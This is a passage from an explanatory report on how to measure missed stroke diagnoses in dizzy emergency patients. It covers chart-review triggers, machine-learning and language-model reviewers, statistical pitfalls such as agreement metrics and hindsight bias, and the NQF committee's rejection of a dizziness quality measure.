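At this limit, 1.2% of the department's 118,262 unflagged cases, or about 1,400, would be missed opportunities. Applying each trigger's yield to all the cases it flagged gives only about 370. We therefore can't tell from this sample whether the triggers flagged nearly all the department's missed opportunities or only about a fifth of them.

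If 0.3% of the unflagged cases had errors, they would contain as many errors as the flagged ones. To rule that out, reviewers would have to read nearly 1,000 unflagged charts and find no errors, which would take about 80 hours.

Even the 1.2% limit holds only if the preliminary review missed nothing and the 251 cases were a random sample. Not all studies plan to sample randomly; Enayati and colleagues intended to match each flagged case to an unflagged one with a similar age, reason for visit and time of arrival. Matching helps researchers see which circumstances make an error more likely, but the matched patients are more like the flagged ones than like everyone else, so researchers can't apply the matched patients' error rate to the whole department.

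A hospital with little time to review charts can concentrate on the unflagged visits most likely to contain errors, such as those followed by an admission just after the time limit. This will find more errors to learn from, but to estimate how many errors the unflagged visits contain, the hospital would also need to review a few randomly chosen charts from every other group and weight each group's result by its size.

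### Machine learning on coded data

One way to reduce the reviewers' reading is to train a program to imitate them. Zimolzak and colleagues did this for their two narrow rules, using flagged charts that clinicians had already judged. They gave the program around 150 items from each patient's record, such as laboratory results, vital signs, orders and visit times. These came from both the index visit and the later hospital stay, so the program was meant to find past errors, not to warn doctors.

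The best program for dizziness was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It marked 39 charts as missed opportunities, and reviewers had already judged 36 of them to be so. This raised the positive predictive value from 48% to 92%. For abdominal pain, the positive predictive value rose from 30% to 93%, and 26 of the 31 missed opportunities were found.

The program would probably do worse on new charts. The researchers divided the charts into a training set and a test set, but reported the results for both together because there were so few charts. A random forest can come close to memorising the charts it has trained on, so its success with them is weak evidence of its accuracy elsewhere. They limited the depth of the trees to reduce this problem, but didn't test the program on patients from another health system.

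There were also more items of data than charts. For dizziness, the researchers started with 148 items and kept those that differed between missed and sound cases at a significance threshold of 0.10. About 15 would be expected to pass by chance even if none of the 148 were related to missed strokes. The researchers also trained the program only on charts where the reviewers' answer was clear, but a hospital would have to deal with unclear ones too.

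A later study suggests that positive predictive value depends heavily on how common errors are in the test set. *Incorporating Machine Learning Driven Factors in the Design of Electronic-triggers* (2025) tested six kinds of machine learning on 124,053 emergency visits, the same number as in the single-department study, with the same split between flagged and unflagged visits. The positive predictive value was between 82% and 100% when the test set contained equal numbers of cases with and without errors, but between 0% and 16% when errors were rare, as they are in practice. The triggers alone had yielded 5% to 8%.

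This can happen even if the programs are just as good at recognising errors, because they raise more false alarms when more charts are free of errors. Suppose a program detects 80% of errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of charts without errors. If half the charts contain errors, 89% of its alarms are correct. If only 7% contain errors, 38% of its alarms are correct, and at 1%, about 7% are.

Overall accuracy does not show the problem. The programs classified 72% to 95% of the charts correctly in the realistic test, but if 95% of charts are sound, a program that never flags anything is also right 95% of the time.

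Zimolzak and colleagues had an easier task because nearly half the cases their dizziness rule had already flagged were missed opportunities. Machine learning may therefore be more useful for refining a narrow rule than for searching all of a department's visits. Confirming this would require new charts from another hospital.

### Six language models as reviewers

Coded data leave out much of what a reviewer relies on, such as the patient's account of the pain, but language models can read the notes. Marks and colleagues gave six models the cases their physicians had reviewed. They had each model label whether there had been a missed opportunity, estimate the probability and explain its answer. They last used the models in March 2026.

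Sensitivity is the share of the physicians' 39 missed opportunities that a model recognised, and specificity is the share of the other cases that it correctly cleared. The last two columns combine both triggers and are calculated from the published percentages. The bottom row shows how a reviewer would score by answering "no" every time.

| Model | Returns: sensitivity | Returns: specificity | Intensive care: sensitivity | Intensive care: specificity | Misses found, of 39 | Agreement with the final verdicts |
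|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.7% | 55.9% | 55.6% | 64.6% | 28 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 57.6% | 22.2% | 86.1% | 19 | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 66.5% | 33.3% | 93.7% | 18 | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 69.4% | 22.2% | 93.7% | 17 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 79.4% | 22.2% | 87.3% | 14 | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 42.9% | 82.9% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 10 | 79% |
| Always "no" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 86% |

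No model was good enough to replace the physicians. Claude Sonnet 4 found the most missed opportunities but also raised 103 false alarms. All six models found a smaller share of the missed opportunities among the transfers to intensive care than among the returns, so a hospital can't assume that a model tested on one trigger will do as well on another.

The models differed mainly in how readily they answered "yes", as their probability estimates show. These estimates can be used to measure how well a model ranks the cases, whatever its threshold for answering "yes". The usual measure, the area under the curve, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen missed opportunity a higher probability than a randomly chosen sound case. Random guessing would score 0.5. For the returns, the six models scored between 0.65 and 0.73, and none was significantly worse than the best. For the transfers,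 GPT-5 scored clearly higher than the others, at 0.82, although its yes-or-no answers had identified only a third of the misses.

A hospital can therefore ignore the yes-or-no answers and set its own threshold. Marks and colleagues looked for the threshold that would let physicians skip the most charts while keeping at least 80% of the missed opportunities. With Claude Sonnet 4 for the returns and GPT-5 for the transfers, physicians could have skipped 142 of the 288 charts and cut their reading from 24 hours to about 12. For the returns, the time per missed opportunity would have fallen from 45 minutes to at most 27.

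That estimate is optimistic because the researchers picked the best model and threshold for each trigger using the same cases on which they measured the savings. They also developed the instructions for all six models using Claude Sonnet 4, which may have given that model an advantage. But the physicians could look anywhere in the record and the models couldn't, so some of the models' mistakes may reflect missing information.

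### Why the model that agreed most found the fewest misses

Marks and colleagues also compared each model with the individual physicians using Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. The physicians averaged 0.78 with one another. GPT-5 mini came closest to that, at 0.75, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored lowest, at 0.31. GPT-5 mini found only 10 of the 39 missed opportunities, so its agreement score alone would make it look better at finding them than it was.

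This is because the right answer was "no" in 249 of the 288 cases. A model that rarely answers "yes" will agree with physicians on nearly all of these, and a "no" can be wrong in only the other 39. GPT-5 mini found 18 fewer misses than Claude Sonnet 4 but raised 72 fewer false alarms, so it matched the final verdict in 54 more cases. Across all six models, the fewer misses a model found, the more often it agreed with the verdicts.

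AC1 corrects for chance agreement, but the correction doesn't remove this advantage. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by one minus the expected agreement. With two possible answers, the expected agreement is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "yes" answers. For a reviewer who always says "no", q is half of 13.5%, or about 6.8%, so the expected agreement is about 13%. The observed agreement is 86%, which gives an AC1 of about 0.85. This reviewer would therefore score higher than every model, and would agree with the final verdicts better than the physicians agreed with one another.

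Cohen's kappa, the measure Lam and colleagues used, calculates expected agreement differently and gives such a reviewer a score of zero. Against the final verdicts, GPT-5 mini would have a kappa of about 0.13 and Claude Sonnet 4 about 0.15, so by this measure the two models are about equally poor and GPT-5 mini's apparent lead disappears.

GPT-5 mini was more cautious and also the worst at ranking the cases, with the lowest area under the curve for both triggers. Marks and colleagues conclude that agreeing with physicians is separate from being able to find errors, though they think agreement may affect whether physicians are willing to use a model.

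*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) describes a test in which a model judges two versions of a clinical note, one correct and one with an inserted error. The model succeeds only if it judges both correctly, so a model that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" fails. Guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Most of the models scored below that, although their overall scores looked reasonable. They often located the relevant passage but gave both versions the same verdict. Some leaned towards "yes" in one language and "no" in another. Inserted errors are simpler than real missed diagnoses, which may consist of a question the doctor never asked, so success on these pairs wouldn't guarantee success on real charts.

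A hospital that uses a model to shorten its list of charts for review has to check some of the charts the model excludes. With the thresholds that Marks and colleagues chose, the 142 excluded charts could have included as many as seven missed opportunities, or 5%. If a physician read 60 such charts and found no errors, the true rate could still be 5%.

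## What later outcomes fail to show

A count of later strokes includes a missed diagnosis only if the patient goes on to have a stroke, has it within the observation window, and has it somewhere the records cover. Most missed diagnoses don't meet all three conditions. The opposite mistake, diagnosing a stroke in someone who hasn't had one, usually leads to no return visit.

### From the excess rate back to the number missed

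Three quantities multiply to give the excess rate:

Excess rate = share of patients with a missed diagnosis × chance that a miss causes an outcome event in the window × chance that the event appears in the records

The worked example earlier had an excess of 15 strokes per 10,000 patients sent home, or 0.15%. Dividing this by the other two quantities gives the share of patients whose stroke or TIA the doctors missed. For the chance that a miss causes a stroke, we can use the 90-day risk after a known stroke or TIA, given earlier as 4% to 18.5%, as rough bounds. If the records are complete, a 4% chance means that doctors missed a stroke or TIA in 0.15 ÷ 0.04, or about 3.8%, of the patients they sent home, and an 18.5% chance means they missed one in about 0.8%.

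| Chance that a miss causes a stroke in the window | Share missed if the records contain every stroke | Share missed if they contain three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| 9.1% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| 18.5% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The same excess could therefore come from about 80 missed patients per 10,000 or from 500. These bounds are rough partly because they cover 90 days, while the excess covers 30. *A 5-Decade Analysis of Incidence Trends of Ischemic Stroke* found a 30-day risk of 4.1% after a TIA, which would put the share missed at 3.7%. The 95% confidence interval for that risk is 2.4% to 6.3%, so the share missed could also range from 2.4% to 6.3%.

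A larger difficulty is that doctors treat the TIAs they recognise. *Enhancing stroke risk prediction in patients with transient ischemic attack* describes a service that treated TIA patients quickly. Only 2.2% had a stroke within 90 days, compared with the 9.1% predicted by a standard risk score. Missed patients don't get this treatment, so their risk may be closer to 9.1%, though that figure is a prediction and wasn't measured in an untreated group. Some missed patients are partly protected because they already take drugs against clots, as did about a quarter of the dizzy patients whom Kerber and colleagues followed in their 2026 study.

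The risk to untreated patients is hard to measure directly. In *Diagnosis of non-consensus transient ischaemic attacks with focal, negative, and non-progressive symptoms*, Tuna and Rothwell (2021) looked for every stroke and sudden, brief neurological symptom that people reported to their doctors in a population of 92,728 in Oxfordshire. They included attacks of vertigo with no other symptom, the kind doctors most often take for an ear problem. But patients classified as having a TIA or minor stroke received preventive treatment, as they should have, so even this study can't show what happens to people who go home without it.

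Under the relation, a change in the excess over time also has three possible explanations. If the excess falls from 15 to 10 per 10,000, doctors may be missing a third fewer strokes, more patients may be taking preventive drugs for other reasons, or more patients may be going to hospitals that the records don't cover.

The 3.8% and 0.8% figures are shares of the patients sent home, not of all strokes and TIAs. If doctors also recognise 300 strokes and TIAs for every 10,000 dizzy patients they send home, they miss more than half of all cases at the 3.8% rate and about a fifth at the 0.8% rate.

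### Missed disease that does no early harm

If a missed diagnosis has a 4% chance of causing a stroke in the window, about 96 of every 100 missed patients won't appear in the count. Finding them requires active follow-up, which means examining patients again whether or not they come back with a new problem. Passive follow-up relies only on existing records.

Comolli, Korda and colleagues (2023), in *Vestibular syndromes, diagnosis and diagnostic errors in patients with dizziness*, studied 1,535 dizzy patients at the emergency department of Bern's university hospital. Within 90 days, 662 of them had a second examination at the hospital's dizziness clinic. The diagnosis changed in 31.4% of these cases. Many of the changes were in patients whose dizziness the emergency doctors hadn't been able to explain. There were 249 such patients, and the clinic found a cause for 145 of them. When the researchers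 excluded patients with unknown causes, the error rate was 18.0%.

Most of these changes would not appear in a count of stroke admissions. Of the 249 unexplained cases, 35 turned out to be a sudden loss of balance function in one ear and 22 a form of migraine. These patients had not been given a correct explanation, which is a diagnostic error under the National Academies' definition, but the delay put few of them in danger.

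In 29 patients, or 4.4% of those followed up, the second examination led to a diagnosis of stroke or TIA that the emergency doctors hadn't made. Six had first received a different specific diagnosis, and 23 had received none. Comolli and colleagues counted a patient with several possible diagnoses as "unknown", so in some of the 23 cases the doctor may have suspected a stroke.

The treating doctors decided who had a second examination, and they may have chosen the patients who worried them most. But even if none of the other 873 patients had a missed stroke or TIA, the share with a missed diagnosis would be 29 of 1,535, or 189 per 10,000. That is more than three times the highest rate of later strokes in the follow-up studies described earlier. Part of the gap arises because Bern is a referral centre, where 10% of the dizzy patients had a stroke, compared with the usual 3–5%. The second diagnosis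 can also be wrong, particularly for a TIA, which often leaves no trace on a scan.

A hospital could avoid the selection problem by re-examining a random sample of the dizzy patients it had sent home. If doctors had missed a stroke or TIA in 3.8% of these patients, a sample of 500 would be expected to include 19 of them, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4% to 5.9%. If doctors had missed 0.8%, the expected number would be four, with an interval of about 0.3% to 2.0%. So 500 examinations could distinguish between these two rates, which 20,000 insurance records can't do. The hospital would need to examine nearly everyone it selected, because patients who have become too disabled to attend are among those it most needs to know about.

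### Strokes and deaths outside the records

Kaiser Permanente is an insurer as well as a hospital group, so it receives claims when its members go to other hospitals. In the 2026 study, 20 of the 94 later stroke admissions appeared only in those claims, including 11 of the 33 severe ones. Without the claims, Kerber and colleagues would have underestimated how many strokes there were and how severe they tended to be.

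They also checked the National Death Index, a register of US deaths, and found four people who had died of a stroke without a recorded stroke admission. Adding these deaths raises the total only from 94 to 98, but it raises the number of severe strokes by 12%, from 33 to 37. Kaiser's own admission records would have contained 22 of those 37.

Linking hospital records to insurance claims and death registers helps find outcomes that the hospital's own records miss, and so does actively searching for them. *Long term risk of stroke after transient ischemic attack*, a meta-analysis, found stroke rates 11% higher in studies that actively looked for strokes than in those that used passive methods. Because these studies followed different patients, other differences between them may explain some of the gap.

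Death registers have their own errors, because a doctor who certifies a sudden death at home may have no scan or autopsy to go on. Counting deaths from many causes reduces reliance on the certified cause. Liberman and Newman-Toker describe an analysis that linked non-life-threatening diagnoses to deaths within the next seven days, across more than 10 million emergency discharges. Such a count must still be compared with a base rate, because some old and ill patients would have died that week whatever the diagnosis.

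Liberman and Newman-Toker argue that a hospital without outside data can still follow its own trend. They also expect efforts to prevent misdiagnosis to reduce deaths as well as delayed admissions, because doctors probably miss a disease for the same reasons in patients who die and patients who survive. Even with aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery that is often fatal, many patients whose diagnosis was missed live long enough to be admitted later. This is a reasonable argument for using admissions to learn why doctors miss a disease. But a trend is reliable only if the hospital's records capture a constant share of events. If the true excess is 15 per 10,000 and that share drops from 80% to 60% because a new hospital opens nearby, the measured excess will fall from 12 to 9 without any improvement in diagnosis.

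### Disease that began after the first visit

Subtracting a base rate corrects the overall rate for coincidental strokes, but it doesn't show which patients' strokes were coincidental. To judge whether a diagnosis was missed in one patient, a reviewer needs evidence of when the disease began. Useful signs include dizziness that never went away between the visits, or a scan that shows older damage beside the new, as in the New Zealand case.

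Active follow-up has a similar weakness if it comes late. A patient who attends a clinic after 90 days may have had a first stroke on day 60. A second examination within a few days leaves less time for a new disease to begin and lets doctors start treatment while it can help most.

### False alarms

A second examination can reveal false alarms, which a count of later strokes leaves out. Emergency doctors in Bern diagnosed 132 patients with a stroke, and 18 of them later received a different diagnosis. Five of the 18 turned out to have had a TIA, which leaves 13 possible false alarms. The doctors diagnosed 49 patients with a TIA, and 15 of those diagnoses later changed, seven of them to stroke, which leaves eight more. The total of about 21 isn't far below the 29 strokes and TIAs that the doctors missed. It may be slightly too high, because four of the 21 patients ended up with no diagnosis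 and could have had a TIA.

Researchers can also start from the patients who received treatment. *Acute dizziness in the emergency department* (Tysland, Ajmi and colleagues, 2026) examined stroke mimics, conditions that resemble a stroke, among patients who had received clot-dissolving drugs. These drugs can cause serious bleeding, so mistaking a mimic for a stroke can harm the patient.

Later outcomes don't reveal unnecessary tests either, but hospitals can count those tests directly. According to guidelines, doctors should diagnose benign paroxysmal positional vertigo at the bedside, without a brain scan. Liberman and Newman-Toker suggest that frequent scans in these patients point to gaps in skill. In Bern, 41% of these patients had an MRI and 8% had a CT scan.

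This limitation matters most when a department tries to improve. Suppose its excess is 15 per 10,000, and its doctors begin to treat another 300 of every 10,000 dizzy patients for a stroke. They are right about 100 and wrong about 200. If each of the 100 would have had a 10% chance of a later stroke without treatment, and treatment prevents all of those strokes, the excess falls from 15 to 5. The 200 patients treated unnecessarily don't affect the figure. A department that reports its excess rate should also report how many dizzy patients it treats for stroke and how many of those diagnoses later prove correct.

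### Patients who never had the test

A test result exists only for patients whom a doctor decided to test, and the course of a disease without treatment is visible only in untreated patients. Computer scientists call this the selective-labels problem, because an earlier decision, not chance, determines which cases have a "label", or known correct answer.

The decision to order a test may depend on things that have little to do with the disease. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit* (2024), Plaum, Visser and colleagues gave Dutch doctors a written case of abdominal pain and varied the patient's medical history. If the patient had a functional disorder, such as irritable bowel syndrome, 75% of the doctors would have ordered an ultrasound to check for appendicitis, compared with 94% if the patient did not. A hospital that studied only its ultrasound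 results would know less about patients with functional disorders, and might wrongly conclude that they had appendicitis less often.

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, studied the same problem in heart attacks. Emergency doctors test only some patients for blocked arteries in the heart. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on the tested patients to predict who had a blockage, then applied it to all patients. It assigned a high risk to many untested patients.

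In such a disagreement, the doctors may have overlooked the risk, or they may have noticed something reassuring that wasn't in the data, such as pain that came on only when they pressed the patient's chest. Untested patients have no test results to show which happened. But a later heart attack can appear in the records even if the patient wasn't tested, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that many of the untested high-risk patients went on to have serious heart problems or die. The doctors' extra knowledge therefore didn't explain all of the disagreement.

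Later events can help check a model's predictions for untested patients. Suppose the model predicts that 20% of 400 untested patients have a blockage, or 80 people. If the doctors had good reasons not to test, the true figure might be 5%, or 20 people. If an untreated blockage has a 10% chance of leading to a recorded heart attack within a month, we would expect eight heart attacks at the 20% rate and two at the 5% rate. As with strokes, the comparison depends on knowing that 10%, and telling such small counts apart reliably takes a large number of patients.

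Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared emergency shifts in which doctors tested more patients with shifts in which they tested fewer. Patients can't choose a shift by how often its doctors order tests. High-risk patients who arrived during shifts with more testing did better, which suggests that the extra tests helped them. The researchers also found that doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who gained nothing from it. So the same doctors were testing too much and too little, and a count of later heart attacks alone would have revealed only the undertesting.

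If a treated patient stays well, that outcome alone doesn't show whether the patient would have had a heart attack without treatment. Differences between shifts can help estimate the average effect of testing, but they don't show what would have happened to any one patient.

### Reviewers who know the outcome

Chart review can fill some of these gaps, but reviewers who know what happened later are prone to hindsight bias. They may also show outcome bias, judging a decision by how it turned out even if it was equally good either way.

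Plaum and colleagues tested both with 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians. Each doctor read four cases and judged whether the care was adequate. Each description ended with a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome, chosen at random. The researchers chose cases in which the care ranged from excellent to poor. In the case with excellent care, which involved a headache, the outcome made no significant difference to the doctors' judgments. The table shows the other three cases.

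| Case and intended quality of care | Outcome given | Doctors who judged the care adequate | Average estimate of the chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | Bad | 44% | 32% |
| | None | 84% | 15% |
| | Good | 88% | 20% |
| Injury, below-average care | Bad | 9% | 44% |
| | None | 31% | 32% |
| | Good | 43% | 32% |
| Chest pain, poor care | Bad | 5% | 62% |
| | None | 8% | 49% |
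| | Good | 24% | 38% |

Knowing the outcome can make doctors judge care more harshly or more leniently. In the abdominal pain case, a bad outcome made their judgments much harsher, and a good one barely changed them. In the chest pain case, about a quarter of the doctors who knew that the patient had recovered accepted the care, while nearly all the others disapproved of it.

van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, found the same leniency towards lucky mistakes. They asked 62 supervisors to mark the work of trainee family doctors. In one case, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovered or deteriorated because of a clot, but the trainee's reasoning was identical. Across six such cases, the average mark was 6.26 out of 10 after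 a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6.

The supervisors then wrote feedback and marked the trainees again, but the extra reflection didn't change the scores. About 97% of their comments were about the trainee's process rather than the result. Telling hospital reviewers to judge the process may therefore not be enough, because they can comment almost entirely on the process and still let the outcome affect their verdict.

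The wording of the question may also matter. *Investigators are human too*, a study of how people judge patient-safety incidents, found that participants held staff more responsible when the outcome was worse. They didn't rate the incidents as more avoidable, but their avoidability ratings were high whatever the outcome, at about 4 out of 5, which may itself be a sign of hindsight bias. Outcome bias also occurs outside medicine. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a well-known 1988 experiment, cites evidence that basketball coaches are more likely to change strategy after a loss, even a narrow one that gives them little information.

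### Whether hiding the outcome helps

Hiding the outcome from reviewers would have prevented most of the unfair criticism in the abdominal pain case, where the care was meant to be good. Of the Dutch doctors who knew of a bad outcome, 56% judged the care inadequate, compared with 16% of those who read no outcome. Hospitals might see a similar benefit if they hid outcomes from their reviewers.

Withholding the outcome would also have led doctors to miss some poor care. In the injury case, 69% of the doctors who were given no outcome recognised that the care was inadequate, compared with 91% of those who knew it had ended badly. Across the three cases in the table, doctors' verdicts matched the intended quality of care an average of 82% of the time when they had no outcome, 77% when they knew of a bad one and 74% when they knew of a good one.

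That is a modest gain overall, but it would be larger for charts flagged by triggers, which all involve a bad outcome but mostly show sound care. Suppose 90 of 100 flagged charts show sound care and reviewers judge them as the doctors judged the abdominal pain case. They would wrongly criticise about 50 of the 90 if they knew the outcome and about 14 if they didn't. Real reviewers are much less harsh, and some find a missed opportunity in fewer than 3% of flagged charts, so hiding the outcome would prevent fewer wrong criticisms in practice.

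Hiding the outcome may also work less well with real charts, which often lack the evidence of a mistake. The Dutch experiment can't show how often this missing evidence would make a poor examination look adequate, because its readers were given descriptions of the care instead of real charts.

A hospital can get some of both benefits by reviewing each chart in two steps. The reviewer first reads the record up to the patient's discharge and writes down which diagnoses and tests the doctor should have considered. The hospital then reveals the outcome, and the reviewer looks for anything they missed the first time. The hospital keeps both verdicts so it can see how much the outcome changed the reviewer's mind.

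The first step should cover how reviewers describe the evidence as well as their final verdict. *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events*, a plan for a review of a chest pain scoring system, warns that assessors who know about a later heart problem may be more likely to call the patient's original story "highly suspicious". If the same thing happened in a review of dizzy patients, reviewers would overstate the evidence before they began to judge the doctor.

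Hiding the outcome works only if reviewers can't guess it. If every chart was flagged by a trigger, they know that something went wrong each time. The hospital therefore has to mix in charts of similar patients who stayed well. Using equal numbers of each doubles the reading but also provides a comparison. If reviewers criticise 30% of the flagged charts and 16% of the others without knowing which are which, knowledge of the outcome can't explain the difference of 14 percentage points.

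## Comparing hospitals and clinicians by later outcomes

An excess stroke rate that is precise for a whole country can be nearly meaningless for one hospital, which may see only one early stroke in three years. This became important in 2021, when Johns Hopkins asked NQF to endorse its dizziness measure. The developers wanted hospitals to use the measure for their own improvement work, but also planned for its use in public reporting and payment.

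### One stroke moves the score by 25

The developers tested the measure on Medicare records from 2015 to 2017, covering 383,017 patients in 967 emergency departments. The average excess was 17.7 strokes per 10,000 visits, and the standard deviation between departments was 30. With that many departments, the 95% margin of error for the average is only about 2.

This is precise enough to show a national trend. The average was 26.6 in 2009–2011 and 20.1 in 2012–2014. It fell by a third in six years, far more than chance would explain. The cause is less clear. Doctors may have missed fewer strokes, but US hospitals also switched to a new set of diagnosis codes in 2015, and the number of departments in the test grew from 804 to 967.

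The numbers for a single department are tiny. The 967 departments averaged about 396 visits each over three years (383,017 ÷ 967), so each early stroke adds about 25 (10,000 ÷ 396) to a department's score. The average excess of 17.7 amounts to 0.7 of a stroke.

If the base rate is 6 per 10,000 a month, as in the Californian studies, the expected number of early strokes is 0.94 for a department with 396 visits and an average record. The table uses the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, to show how often such a department would get each score by luck.

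| Early strokes in three years | Chance | Score, if late strokes are average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | −6 |
| 1 | 37% | 19 |
| 2 | 17% | 45 |
| 3 or more | 7% | 70 or higher |

The middle half of the real scores ran from −7 to 31, so much of the spread would have appeared even if every department had been equally good. Doctors can't miss fewer than zero strokes, so a negative score is partly luck, but a ranking would put departments with negative scores at the top. At the other end, about 15 of 967 equally good departments would have four or more early strokes by chance.

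### How much of the spread is real

Signal-to-noise reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between departments:

Reliability = variance of real differences ÷ (variance of real differences + variance from chance)

A value of 1 means that all the variation is real, and 0 means that it is all chance. The developers reported a median of 0.59, below the 0.7 that reviewers usually look for. The median rose with department size, from 0.58 for departments with 250 to 499 visits to 0.71 for those with 500 to 749 and 0.81 for those with 750 or more.

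The test left out departments with fewer than 250 visits over the three years, where one stroke would change the score by more than 40. That left 967 of 5,503 facilities. The minimum wasn't part of the measure's official definition, so one of the methods reviewers objected that the test didn't match how hospitals would use the measure.

Even 0.59 may be too high. The variance of the actual scores was about 900 (30 squared). Under the assumptions in the table, chance alone would produce a variance of about 615, which leaves 285 for real differences and gives a reliability of about 0.32. If none of the early strokes were coincidences, the reliability would still be about 0.5.

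The reviewers noticed that a curiously large number of departments had a reliability of exactly 1, which could explain the gap, and asked whether these were the ones with no strokes. Some formulas estimate the chance variation from a department's own count. If the count is zero, the estimated variation is also zero, so a department with almost no information appears to be perfectly measured. The developers hadn't specified their formula clearly enough for the reviewers to check whether this had happened.

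The developers replied that their Medicare sample represented only about 20% of the patients whom emergency departments send home. Five times as many visits would cut the variance due to chance to a fifth, which would raise even the lower estimate from 0.32 to about 0.7. But the additional patients would mostly be younger and have fewer strokes, so the gain would probably be smaller.

Small hospitals would still be hard to compare, and they may be where doctors miss the most strokes. National Quality Forum's *Neurology, Spring 2021 Cycle* (2021) includes the developers' analysis of ten years of Medicare data from 5,472 facilities. Patients at smaller facilities had more strokes after dizziness visits, mostly in the first two weeks. The analysis found this difference by pooling nearly 1.5 million visits in each group, but the pooled data don't show which small hospitals were responsible.

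### Objections and replies

The American Medical Association and the Federation of American Hospitals, an industry group, questioned whether patients would learn anything from the scores. Of the 967 departments, 627 were rated "better" than the national average and none were rated "worse", while eight had a statistically significant excess.

The "better" ratings are especially doubtful. A department with no early strokes in 396 visits could still have a true rate of up to 76 per 10,000, by the rule of three described earlier. The average early rate, including coincidental strokes, would be about 24 per 10,000, so a department would need about 1,250 visits without an early stroke to show that its rate was below average.

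The developers blamed the shortage of outliers on the limited data. They pointed to their ten-year analysis, in which some hospitals had no excess and others had more than 150 strokes per 10,000 visits above the base rate. They regarded much of this range as real, and estimated the imprecision at no more than about 20 per 10,000 for departments with 20 to 200 dizziness discharges a year. That estimate is too low for the smallest departments, because one with 20 discharges a year has only 200 in ten years, and a single stroke changes its rate by 50 per 10,000.

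Both organisations also objected to the lack of risk adjustment (correcting scores for differences between hospitals' patients). The developers replied that each hospital's patients serve as their own control, and that adjusting for age or race could hide the disparities they wanted to expose. One of the methods reviewers pointed out that hospitals could report separate rates for each group instead.

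The developers' reply addresses coincidental strokes, but not differences in how many patients already have a stroke when they arrive. Suppose two departments each see 10,000 dizzy patients and miss 30% of strokes and TIAs. The first has 200 cases and misses 60, while the second has 400 and misses 120. If a tenth of the missed patients later have a stroke admission, the first department has six excess strokes and the second has 12, although their doctors are equally good. Subtracting the later stroke rate doesn't remove this difference.

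Counting patients who leave against medical advice could also be unfair to hospitals and clinicians, because the doctors may have wanted to do more tests. In the nine-state study, these patients had almost three times the odds of a probable missed stroke. The developers said they had excluded these patients, although the official description listed no exclusions.

### The pressure to scan and admit

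Committee members feared that hospitals would respond by scanning and admitting many more dizzy patients. National Quality Forum's *Neurology Standing Committee* (2021) records one member's warning that emergency doctors would face conflicting pressures to order fewer scans and to miss fewer strokes.

Doing more CT scans wouldn't necessarily improve a hospital's score. According to the measure's developers, CT misses more than 90% of fresh strokes at the back of the brain that cause dizziness, so many more scans could bring little benefit. Admitting more patients would improve the score more, whether or not doctors diagnosed them correctly, because the measure covers only patients sent home. Recording a different diagnosis for the more worrying patients would also work better than scanning.

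The developers agreed that hospitals should track CT and MRI use alongside the stroke rate. They also argued that better diagnosis would reduce scanning. At Johns Hopkins Hospital, a service called Tele-Dizzy let specialists assess dizzy emergency patients remotely. Of its 287 patients, 24% had a brain scan, compared with 53% of similar patients who came in when the service was closed.

### Whether hospitals had a proven remedy

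The measure was defeated by the objection that hospitals had no proven way to improve their scores. The developers' main candidate was HINTS, a bedside eye-movement examination that helps distinguish a stroke from an inner-ear disorder. Specialists perform it very accurately, and the developers cited a study in which specially trained emergency doctors did nearly as well. But most emergency clinicians lack special training, and Guideline Central's *Acute Dizziness and Vertigo in the Emergency Department* (2023) concludes that the test is inaccurate when those clinicians use it routinely.

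Tele-Dizzy avoids this problem by using specialists. The specialists diagnosed a stroke in 7.0% of their patients, compared with 0.3% of the comparison group. None of their 287 patients later returned with a stroke, which the developers presented as a 100% fall in the excess. But the hospital's earlier excess was only 0.1%, so even if the service had no effect, about 0.3 strokes would be expected among 287 patients, and there would be a 75% chance of seeing none.

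For the last step, from diagnosis to fewer strokes, the developers cited drug trials. Pooled results from more than 10,000 patients with a TIA or minor stroke showed that treatment in the first 24 hours cut the risk of a major stroke over the next 21 days by 34%. Each step was plausible, but nobody had shown that a hospital would have fewer strokes among its dizzy patients after adopting the new examination. The committee's chair called the link somewhat indirect.

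The rules didn't clearly require such proof. They required data linking the outcome to at least one feature of care, and the developers had linked it to several. For example, the odds of a probable miss were 57% higher in the departments with the fewest patients than in those with the most. NQF's own staff had recommended a pass. But the committee wanted an action that hospitals could take, and a small department can't simply become a large one. The developers answered that nobody was running programmes to improve the diagnosis of dizziness because nobody could measure the results.

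### Two failed votes

The committee voted against the evidence by nine to four after its meeting in June 2021. The developers asked it to reconsider, partly because attendance had been patchy and their leader, David Newman-Toker, hadn't been allowed to present the measure. He had a conflict of interest because he was a member of the committee. The measure lost again, by ten votes to five, after a second meeting in October. Both meetings lost their quorum, so members voted online after receiving a recording.

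A measure had to meet the evidence criterion before it could go further, so the full committee never voted on this measure's reliability or validity. A separate methods panel had already rated both as moderate. The committee's votes therefore didn't establish that the measure was statistically unsound, though many members shared the statistical doubts.

The developers withdrew the measure to strengthen it for a future round, and later submitted the newer version that the Partnership for Quality Measurement's committee recommended.

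### What became of the AVERT trial

The developers had told the October meeting that early results from a trial called AVERT supported their case. In the trial, staff recorded dizzy patients' eye movements with video goggles. The developers said that expert assessment of eye movements had roughly doubled the detection rate.

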